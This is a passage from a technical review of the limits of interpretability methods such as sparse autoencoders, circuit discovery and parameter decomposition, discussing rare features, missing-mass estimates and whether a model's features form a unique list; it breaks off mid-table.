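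Negative findings are harder to interpret. In about half of the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for a rhyming word that the model had planned before writing the line. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked the relevant latents. Error nodes can also hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, but could not tell what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes.

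### Why there is no single percentage

For the 10-million-latent dictionary on the 18-layer model, the unexplained share can be anything from about a tenth to a half.

| What the figure measures | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| Normalised squared error in the MLP outputs | 11.5% |
| Direct input to nodes, weighted by influence (1 − completeness score) | 20% |
| Influence traced back to the prompt (1 − replacement score) | 39% |
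| Test prompts on which the replacement model, without error nodes, chose a different token | about 50% |

No formula converts one of these figures into another. Reconstruction error includes directions that later layers may ignore. Path scores count only what reaches the output on a particular prompt, and because they use absolute values, error contributions of +5 and −5 count as 10 even if they cancel. Judging whether a prompt has been explained involves the whole graph, because where the errors fall matters as well as their total. For example, six graphs that score 1 and four that score 0 might fully explain the MLPs' part in six answers, while ten graphs that each score 0.6 might not fully explain it in any, although both sets average 0.6.

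The measures can also rank dictionaries differently. Zhuo and colleagues trained four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, and the one that left the most variance unexplained, 32%, had the second-highest replacement score. It used 452 active latents per token, while the others used 360 or fewer, and they attribute its score to the additional paths that the extra latents provided.

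## Rare features and the long tail of behaviour

If most missing features are rare, a catalogue could cover nearly everything a model usually does and still lack most of its entries. Chris Olah made this case in a note on "dark matter" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection that Anthropic asked readers to treat like preliminary results from a lab meeting. His argument has four steps:

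1. An SAE resolved 13 million features (latents, in the terms used here), including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods.
2. Claude also knows about particular coffee shops and street intersections in the city, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks.
3. The model therefore probably has at least a hundred times as many features, most of them correspondingly rarer in its training text.
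4. Without a breakthrough in method, researchers may never resolve features below some frequency.

A hundredfold increase would mean 1.3 billion features. Olah used "dark matter" in its original astronomical sense, for matter that nobody can observe directly but whose influence is visible. He added that models may have a great many features for memorised text, each active extremely rarely. Rare features might then be the vast majority, though he considered them less important because each one is seldom active.

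### Does every fact need its own feature?

The third step assumes roughly one feature for each thing the model has learned about, but a model can combine features. With 1,000 features for streets, it could represent any of 499,500 pairs of streets without a dedicated feature for any intersection. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, so a dictionary with no latent for the city could still preserve the information.

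The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* mentions theory and experiments suggesting that the number of facts a model can store grows with the square of its residual stream's width. The post's guess for Claude 3 Sonnet, the model that Templeton and colleagues studied, is a width of about 8,200. Squaring that gives about 67 million, more than 13 million but far less than 1.3 billion. This is only a rough guide, because the square is multiplied by an unknown constant, which could be large or small, and a model may store many facts without a separate feature for each.

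However, a shop's name and address are arbitrary facts that can't be inferred from other knowledge, so a model may not be able to recall them by combining general features. A layer could also have room for a billion features, because superposition lets it hold an enormous number that seldom occur together. Olah's hundredfold estimate is therefore plausible, but it is based on the number of things the model has learned about, and nobody has measured how many features these require.

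A larger dictionary splits some of a smaller one's latents into more specific ones and also adds latents for things the smaller one didn't cover, so counting latents doesn't settle the number of features either. One San Francisco latent in the smallest of Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. The larger dictionaries also have latents for earthquakes that seem unrelated to anything nearby in the smallest.

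### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues tested whether their dictionaries covered whole families of concepts. They gave Sonnet a prompt naming a concept, took the five most active latents on the final token, and had Sonnet describe what each one responds to. A person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The test could miss a latent that ranked below the top five or had a poor description, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

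The researchers then compared coverage with frequency, using 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

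| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents | Even chance of a latent at roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a good latent for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead. They still expect better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

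By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If an SAE also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to latents multiplied by training steps, so a hundred times as many latents would take about 10,000 times as much compute. This supports Olah's fourth step for SAEs trained in the usual way. He left open whether a far more efficient method exists.

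The frequency results do not prove that Sonnet has features for the missing concepts. The SAEs' training text was very similar to Sonnet's own, so a rare concept might lack a latent because the SAE had too few examples to learn from, or because Sonnet never formed a feature for it. If the SAE had too few examples, better-chosen training text could help.

### Dictionaries for rare concepts

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes SAEs trained on text from a single domain. The latents of the medical SAEs were more specific and easier to interpret than the medical latents in Gemma Scope. The paper also reports very little linear or nonlinear error, and concludes that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature the domain requires.

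That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, since a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss features. Even if it were true, a complete catalogue would need a dictionary for every domain, including ones nobody has thought to sample. But the result suggests that someone interested in one subject, such as medical advice, may not need to train a billion-latent dictionary for everything.

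Lamsiyah and colleagues report that access to rare concepts also improves with specialised sampling and with tilted risk, a training objective that gives more weight to poorly reconstructed examples. One method in the artificial test with 128 known features sets in advance how often its latents should be active. It recovered every feature when those settings covered the true range of frequencies, but only five with the wrong settings. A researcher looking for unknown rare features in a real model does not know the right settings.

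### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory of how long the tail might be. They suppose that prediction depends on separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law:

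p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where p(k) is the share of predictions that use the k-th most common quantum. In the simplest version, each prediction uses one quantum, and learning any quantum reduces the loss by the same amount on the predictions that use it. The loss that remains after a network has learned the first n quanta is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the others, which is approximately proportional to n^(−α).

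The same sum applies to a catalogue if researchers find the most common skills first. After they catalogue N skills, the share of predictions that use an uncatalogued one is proportional to N^(−α). If α is small, rare skills together account for a large share of predictions, so the uncatalogued share falls slowly as the catalogue grows.

| α | Uncovered share removed by a hundredfold larger catalogue | Growth needed to halve the uncovered share |
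|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 4 times |
| 0.24 | 67% | 18 times |
| 0.1 | 37% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.083 | 32% | about 4,200 times |

The value 0.083 comes from the loss of six Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes. Michaud and colleagues left out the seventh and largest model because it did not fit the curve. An earlier study of other models found 0.076.

They also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped tokens whose predictions depended on the model's parameters in similar ways. One group consisted of numbers that continue a sequence. Group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, which implies an α of 0.24, whereas the loss curve implied a slope of −1.08.

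Michaud and colleagues estimate that the slope is uncertain by at least 0.2, so the two estimates are compatible. But the groups are also compatible with any α between 0.04 and 0.44, and over that range a catalogue a hundred times larger would remove between 17% and 87% of the uncovered share. The experiment also provides little evidence about skills used less than once in 10,000 tokens, which would make up most of the catalogue's missing entries.

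The dictionaries for Sonnet are further, weak evidence that α is small. If concept frequencies followed the same law with α = 0.5, and each dictionary covered the most common concepts first, a dictionary with 12 times as many live latents should reach concepts about 40 times rarer. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had 12 times as many live latents as their smallest, but reached concepts only about 12 times rarer, as expected if α were close to zero. However, this evidence comes from only three dictionaries, and some of the extra latents did not go to new concepts.

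The theory may also be wrong about what models learn. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 separate skills, and networks learned these roughly in order of frequency, improving abruptly on each. But in the Pythia models, performance on most tokens improved at several model sizes, so if models do learn discrete skills, most predictions must use more than one. Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and that skills may depend on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts well how loss falls as models grow, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with more training steps.

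A real model's tail must also end somewhere. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) presents a version of the theory in which the number of skills a model learns is limited by both its parameters and the amount of distinct text it has seen, since repeating text adds no new rare skills. Suppose α is 0.1 and a model has learned a billion skills. The uncatalogued part of what the model can do is then proportional to N^(−0.1) minus 1,000,000,000^(−0.1), which reaches zero when N is a billion. Going from a million entries to 100 million would remove 74% of it, twice the 37% in the table. Over a smaller range, the slow decline could be hard to distinguish from the fitted error floor of SAEs.

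### Estimating what a sample has missed

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a sample has missed without assuming a power law. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), and geneticists now use it to decide how many more genomes to sequence. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before, is

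(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

Suppose researchers identified the main mechanism behind a model's answer to each of 1,000 random prompts, and 120 mechanisms appeared only once. They could then estimate that 12% of new prompts would use a mechanism missing from their list. If they removed one of the 1,000 prompts at random, the chance that its mechanism appeared nowhere else in the sample would be 120 in 1,000. The chance for a new prompt should be almost the same, since it is also a random prompt, compared with 1,000 others instead of 999.

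*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the estimate. With probability at least 1 − γ, it is within

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the true missing mass, where n is the number of observations. At 95% confidence, this comes to 16 percentage points for 1,000 observations and half a point for a million. Typical errors are smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n, which corresponds to an error of about 2.5 points for 1,000 observations.

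The estimate gives the share of cases missed, not the number of mechanisms missing. The uncovered 12% could consist of 1,200 mechanisms that each explain one prompt in 10,000, or of 1.2 million that each explain one in 10 million, and a sample of 1,000 prompts would look much the same either way. The estimate also applies only to prompts like those in the sample, so it may reveal little about rare harmful behaviour that only unusual prompts bring out.

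The basic Good-Turing method assumes that each observation is of one kind, but an activation usually contains several features. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) estimates how many new traits one more observation would reveal when each observation can have several. It leaves for future work how many new traits a larger set of further observations would reveal, which is closer to what someone planning a bigger dictionary would need to know.

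Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this kind for an SAE dictionary. The closest work concerns what models know or what their training text contains. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of this kind of estimate to measure how much knowledge a model has but has not yet expressed. The share counted as already seen falls as the method extrapolates further. *Forking* (2026) estimates how often a passage will continue in a way absent from the training text. Its estimates closely matched how novelty changed with frequency, but were too low overall.

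Applying the method to a dictionary is difficult because a dictionary has a fixed list of latents. When a feature with no latent occurs, it only adds to the error or changes the coefficients of other latents, so researchers cannot count it as a new kind. By counting the latents that fire once in a sample, they would therefore estimate how often the dictionary's other latents will fire, but would learn nothing about features the dictionary lacks.

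Researchers could instead train several dictionaries and compare their latents, but a latent that appears in only one of them need not be rare. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents recurred in dictionaries trained from different random starts when 64 latents could be active at once, and almost none did when 256 could. In the 64-latent setting, frequency alone only weakly predicted which latents recurred, scoring 0.610 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while six statistics together scored 0.869. Good–Turing may be more useful for mechanisms that people have identified on random prompts, provided they can tell when two prompts involve the same mechanism.

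### The tail within a single prediction

Even on one prompt, a small part of a model may determine its most likely answer, while a much larger part affects the probabilities of the alternatives. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured this in ten models with 7–14 billion parameters, using short passages from Wikipedia. They treated each model as a graph in which every attention head contributes a separate edge for each pair of tokens it connects. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million such edges for a 100-token input.

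To find a small subgraph, they started from the last token's final vector and worked backwards. At each step they added the available edge that contributed the largest share of its destination's input, measured by the size of the vector it carried. They then set all other edges to zero and compared the output probabilities with the full model's.

About 0.1% of the edges (about 5,000 in the 100-token example) were enough to recover the most likely next token. About 1% (50,000) recovered the tokens that make up the top 40–60% of the probability, and going further took roughly 10% (500,000). The smallest subgraph consisted mostly of early layers and was fairly stable, with two random inputs sharing about half of the heads and other components involved. Later layers and attention heads made up more of what the larger subgraphs added.

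Predicting rarer words used more of the network, with correlations between a word's frequency and the computation needed to predict it ranging from −0.22 to −0.45 across the models. A circuit tested only on whether it gives the model's top answer may therefore omit much of what the model computes, especially when the model is uncertain. This matters in ordinary use because programs often choose at random among several likely tokens.

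These sizes are upper limits for the most efficient subgraph. A large vector doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output, so a better method might find smaller subgraphs. Setting edges to zero can also push activations outside their normal range, which could make a subgraph look worse than it is. Kervadec and colleagues chose this method because testing the causal effect of millions of edges on thousands of passages would have taken too much computation.

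## Whether there is a single list of features to complete

Estimating how many features a dictionary has missed assumes that the model has a definite set of them. If researchers can divide the same activations into features in several correct ways, they have no single total to measure progress against.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Complete here means that no part is missing, the first of the five senses given earlier. Atomic means that the units don't break down into smaller ones. Several kinds of experiment now count against some researchers' hope that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

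### Splitting and absorption

In the earlier San Francisco example, larger dictionaries had several narrower latents in place of one, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite another case, from the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied. One latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text. Both lists of features describe the same model, and neither is obviously wrong.

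Sparsity can also favour latents for combinations of features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them for a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Suppose the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each has strength 1. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the blue square exactly, but the coefficients sum to 2 with six latents and √2 (about 1.41) with nine, so an SAE penalty on this sum favours the nine. If only one latent may be active at a time, the nine-latent dictionary also gives a better reconstruction, because a single colour or shape latent captures only half of the blue square's squared length. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, 10,000 latents could replace 200 without representing anything new.

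Absorption is a related problem, in which a specific latent represents a general feature on some inputs in place of the general feature's own latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) illustrates it with a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion", citing Chanin and colleagues. In the table below, the two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dictionary A has one latent for each. Dictionary B replaces the "lion" latent with one that points halfway between the two directions.

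| Word | Activation | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| lion | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, and B is sparser. But B's first latent, which people would label "starts with L", is inactive on "lion", so someone who used it to detect words starting with L would miss that word. They couldn't detect this mistake from the reconstruction error.

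### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues developed a technique called stitching to find out what larger SAEs add. They insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by their similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller SAE. This similarity predicted fairly well whether the error would fall.

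For GPT-2 small, a dictionary with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in a dictionary with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". So at this small scale, enlarging the dictionary mostly added new information, which fits the view that small dictionaries are missing features.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

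Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of atomic features, since small dictionaries omit information and large ones contain compounds. The evidence for compounds is weaker than the evidence for omissions. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the Einstein direction could resemble those of related concepts even if the model uses it as a single unit. They also studied only two fairly small models, and none of their dictionaries had millions of latents.

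### Different lists from the same data

Two dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP in Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed, which sets the random starting weights. They then paired the latents one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once by the directions the SAEs read from and once by the directions they write to. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For a dictionary with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

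Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls toward zero. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A catalogue made from another seed would have lacked that entry. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, while longer training increased that fraction.

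The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 25 or 50 million tokens, reconstruction was generally close to the reference. But for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that the list of latents has settled.

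Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the lists would converge with enough data under certain conditions. The two most relevant here are that training finds the best possible dictionary and that all the best dictionaries contain the same latents, possibly in a different order. The seed experiments do not show which of these conditions fails. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to training, which can settle on many different solutions. If that fully explains the disagreement, a unique list may exist that current methods fail to find.

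Experiments on artificial data show that even when a correct list of features exists, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain most of the variance in the activations and still miss most of the features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, but another type recovered only three features while explaining about 67% of the variance.

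### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers can't check the latents of a real language model against a known list, so they rely on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues examined whether these tests can distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. In one control, they fixed the directions that the SAE writes to at random values and trained everything else. In another, they fixed the directions it reads from. In a third, they let the directions it writes to move during training, but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or higher.

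SAEs trained under the third constraint described earlier score close to fully trained ones. On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 160 active latents, one type of SAE explained 85% of the variance when fully trained and 79% under this constraint. For another type, automatically generated descriptions of the latents predicted with 88% accuracy when they would be active, compared with 90% after full training. The constrained SAEs also did as well as fully trained ones at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing what it says about the language people speak in Paris.

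However, these directions were less random than they may sound. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature initially at right angles to it. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The constrained SAE could therefore have learned a great deal. With completely fixed random directions, the explained variance fell to 58% and factual edits worked less well.

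Even so, SAEs with completely random directions sometimes did as well as fully trained ones when the task was to find a single latent that predicts a concept. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Stable regions behind unstable latents

Two dictionaries with different latents may still represent the same space of activations. Suppose some activations lie in a plane. One dictionary might describe them with a north–south axis and an east–west axis, and another with two diagonal axes. No latent in the first has the same direction as a latent in the second, but either dictionary can describe every point in the plane.

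Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this pattern in 96 TopK SAEs that they trained on the same GPT-2 layer with different seeds. They counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had a latent that wrote in a similar direction, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and more often responded to details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

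Individual unstable latents seldom reappeared, but they occupied a similar region of activation space from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the proposed explanation on artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every dictionary, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

This is good evidence that some of the disagreement comes from different choices of axes. It would also explain why more training need not eliminate the disagreement. In GPT-2, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. But by the researchers' measure, the unstable latents spanned roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, and the stable ones 80%. Agreement about such a large region leaves most questions about its contents open. Gerasimov and colleagues also do not claim that different choices of axes explain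 every unstable latent.

Their random control was also more encouraging than those of Korznikov and colleagues. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions could still score well. Reappearance across seeds therefore reflects something about trained models that description scores don't.

### Features that are curves

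Some features may not fit a single direction. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 latents reconstructed the names of the weekdays as points around a cycle, which makes sense because Monday follows Sunday. A running count, such as the number of characters in a line, could lie along a curve with neighbouring numbers close together. A catalogue could list the weekdays as seven days, two axes or one circular feature, and the number of entries would depend on that choice.

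As a dictionary of straight directions grows, it can keep reconstructing such a feature more accurately without finding a new one. Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the SAE reconstructs each point using only the nearest latent, with the best possible coefficient.

| Latents spaced around the circle | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 24 | 0.6% |
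| 1,000 | 0.0003% |

If two latents could be active at once, four latents, one for each direction along two axes, could reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. Their coefficients would sum to about 1.27 on average, compared with 1 or slightly less for a single nearby latent. A penalty on that sum therefore favours the longer list, which has a latent near each point. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on a circle and found that they covered it with dozens of latents.

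They then asked what this would do to a large dictionary. In their model, training distributes a fixed number of latents among features so as to minimise the total loss. Suppose that the most common feature is curved, and that its loss falls as n^(−β) when it receives n latents. Every other feature needs only one latent, and the k-th most common occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). One more latent then reduces the loss by an amount proportional to

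- β · n^(−(1+β)) if it goes to the curved feature;
- k^(−(1+α)) if it goes to the k-th feature, which had none.

The best allocation makes these two savings equal. The next table works this out for α = 0.5 and β = 0.05.

| Latents in the dictionary | Features found | Latents on the curved feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.11 million | 89% |
| 10 million | 0.56 million | 94% |
| 100 million | 2.9 million | 97% |

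Michaud and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation, where a dictionary with 100 million latents captured only 3 million features. More generally, if every feature is curved in this way, the number of features captured grows more slowly than the dictionary when β is smaller than α, and in proportion to it when β is larger.

Nobody knows which case applies to real models. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for artificial spheres whose points were all the same distance from the centre. When they also varied that distance, as the strength of a real feature would vary, extra latents stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension. They consider this result probably the strongest argument against the problem being serious. If SAEs were using many latents to represent a single curve, neighbouring latents should also point in almost the same direction, but the researchers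 rarely found such latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs do not depend on a dictionary, but they may not be unique either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation in toy models and found that several circuits, and several interpretations of them, could meet current standards at once.

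In that paper, the researchers looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the correct output was "D". The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training text, and ran the ACDC algorithm three times on each band and on a mixed control. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and used different edges, which might suggest that the models handle rare tokens differently.

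Further tests did not support this. Edges found with only one band also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the methods distinguished the circuits for the two rules. The main experiment could still have missed very small differences, or differences inside a single head or MLP.

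A circuit's measured accuracy depends on how strictly researchers test it. If they keep every outgoing edge from each selected part, instead of only the selected edges, accuracy can rise by up to 85 percentage points. Keeping the extra edges hides which edges matter.

Backup parts are one simple explanation for the differences. When two parts are interchangeable, as in the OR gates described earlier, the algorithm may keep either one, and slightly different prompts can change which one it keeps even if the mechanism stays the same.

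Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to make the results more stable. They randomly delete examples from the data, run a circuit-finding algorithm on what is left, and repeat this many times. A part enters the final circuit only if more than a fraction τ of the runs include it. If more than τ exclude it, it stays out, and otherwise the method gives no verdict. With high confidence, each verdict on a part would remain the same after any

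r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, removals or substitutions in the data, where p is the probability of deleting each example and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. On language tasks with GPT-2 small, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy.

The guarantee covers changes to the data for one algorithm, and does not show that the circuit is unique. In the earlier example with two identical sub-circuits, an algorithm that always deleted C₂ first would always return C₁, a stable answer that omits half the mechanism. If the algorithm instead returned C₁ in half the runs and C₂ in the other half, neither would be certain enough to include.

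### What to put in the catalogue

One response to these results is to look for a better unit. Researchers could list whole regions of activation space, so that the weekdays form one two-dimensional entry, or keep only latents that recur across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the second approach and built new dictionaries from the most stable latents of many runs. After a little more training, these explained almost as much variance as the original dictionaries. Others hope to find the right unit in the model's weights instead of its activations. A better unit might make a finished list possible, but stability alone would not show that the list is right, since a method can make the same mistake every time. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

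Researchers could also accept several catalogues as equivalent, much as two maps can use different coordinates for the same country. This seems reasonable for the Pythia circuits, because the researchers tested each circuit on the other conditions and found that they worked interchangeably. It is harder to justify for dictionaries, because nobody has shown that the unmatched latents of one seed can be translated into those of another without losing anything. If the catalogues are equivalent, only statements that hold in all of them describe the model, so claims that a feature is absent would need particular care. For example, one of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries had a latent for country abbreviations in legal citations, but another did not.

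The remaining option is to judge a catalogue by how useful it is. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way of dividing up activations, without claiming that it is exhaustive. This is the easiest position to defend for current dictionaries, provided that random directions would fail the test of usefulness. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting both the reconstruction error and how many latents recur across seeds. But a dictionary chosen for one task can be complete only for that task, and a new question may require a different dictionary.

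## Decomposing the weights, and training models to be easier to explain

Dictionaries describe a model's activations, which are the results of its computation. The weights determine that computation, so some researchers try to divide the weights into parts instead. In parameter decomposition, they write the weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which the model should need on any one input. Any combination of these components is a possible set of weights for the original architecture, whereas a transcoder is a different network from the MLP it imitates, usually a wider one, and may reach the same output by different steps.

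### Splitting a weight matrix

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a whole language model, although a small one. Their method, which the AI company Goodfire published in May 2026, is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each product uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. Given an activation h, it computes the number v·h and outputs u multiplied by that number, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. C can be larger than the number of rows or columns in W, so the subcomponents can describe computations on features in superposition.

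Δ is what remains of W after subtracting the subcomponents. Adding Δ to the subcomponents therefore gives exactly W, however poor the subcomponents are, just as h = ĥ + e holds for every dictionary. But training also pushes Δ towards zero.

A second neural network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance g at each token, from 0 to 1. If g is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent should not affect the model's output. If g is 1, the subcomponent must be left unchanged. To test these estimates, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1 and compare the model's output probabilities with the original ones. Training rewards close agreement and low importances, and penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs.

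Nobody could try every combination of values for m. VPD draws some at random and finds others by adversarial ablation, which repeatedly adjusts the values of m to change the output as much as possible. Random tests alone could easily miss the worst cases, as random subsets did for the IOI circuit.

### Two components that cancel

The test covers all combinations because removing every supposedly unused part at once can give a misleading result. For example, one component might add 5 to an answer's score, while component A adds 3 and component B subtracts 3.

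| What is ablated | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| A and B | 5 |
| A only | 2 |
| B only | 8 |
| Half of A | 3.5 |

A test that removed A and B together would show no effect and classify both as unused. VPD has to count both as important, because removing only one would have an effect. Since training penalises importance, it also discourages the creation of such pairs.

Without this requirement, a decomposition could be a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine giving every training input its own component that produces the right output, and marking all the other components as unimportant for that input. Keeping only the important component would reproduce the model perfectly on the training data but would reveal nothing about how the model works. The scheme fails if the unimportant components can be present in any combination, because they interfere with one another.

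The same requirement should prevent the splitting that makes dictionaries grow without finding anything new. If VPD replaced one mechanism with ten copies, each marked as important on a tenth of the inputs, the output would be ten times too large whenever all ten were switched on. In the experiments, the number of subcomponents in use stayed about the same when the researchers allowed half, twice or four times as many, while the number of transcoder latents in use increased with dictionary size. This is one of the few signs that a list of a language model's parts might stop growing. But a stable count is weaker evidence than a stable list, since two runs could find the same number of different subcomponents.

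### Results on a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 were important at each token. The decomposition leaves out the embedding and unembedding, which share one matrix containing more than half of the model's parameters.

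The next table shows the model's loss under different ablations, all with Δ removed. The last column shows what fraction of its training the model had completed when it first reached the same loss.

| What the model runs on | Loss | Share of training compute |
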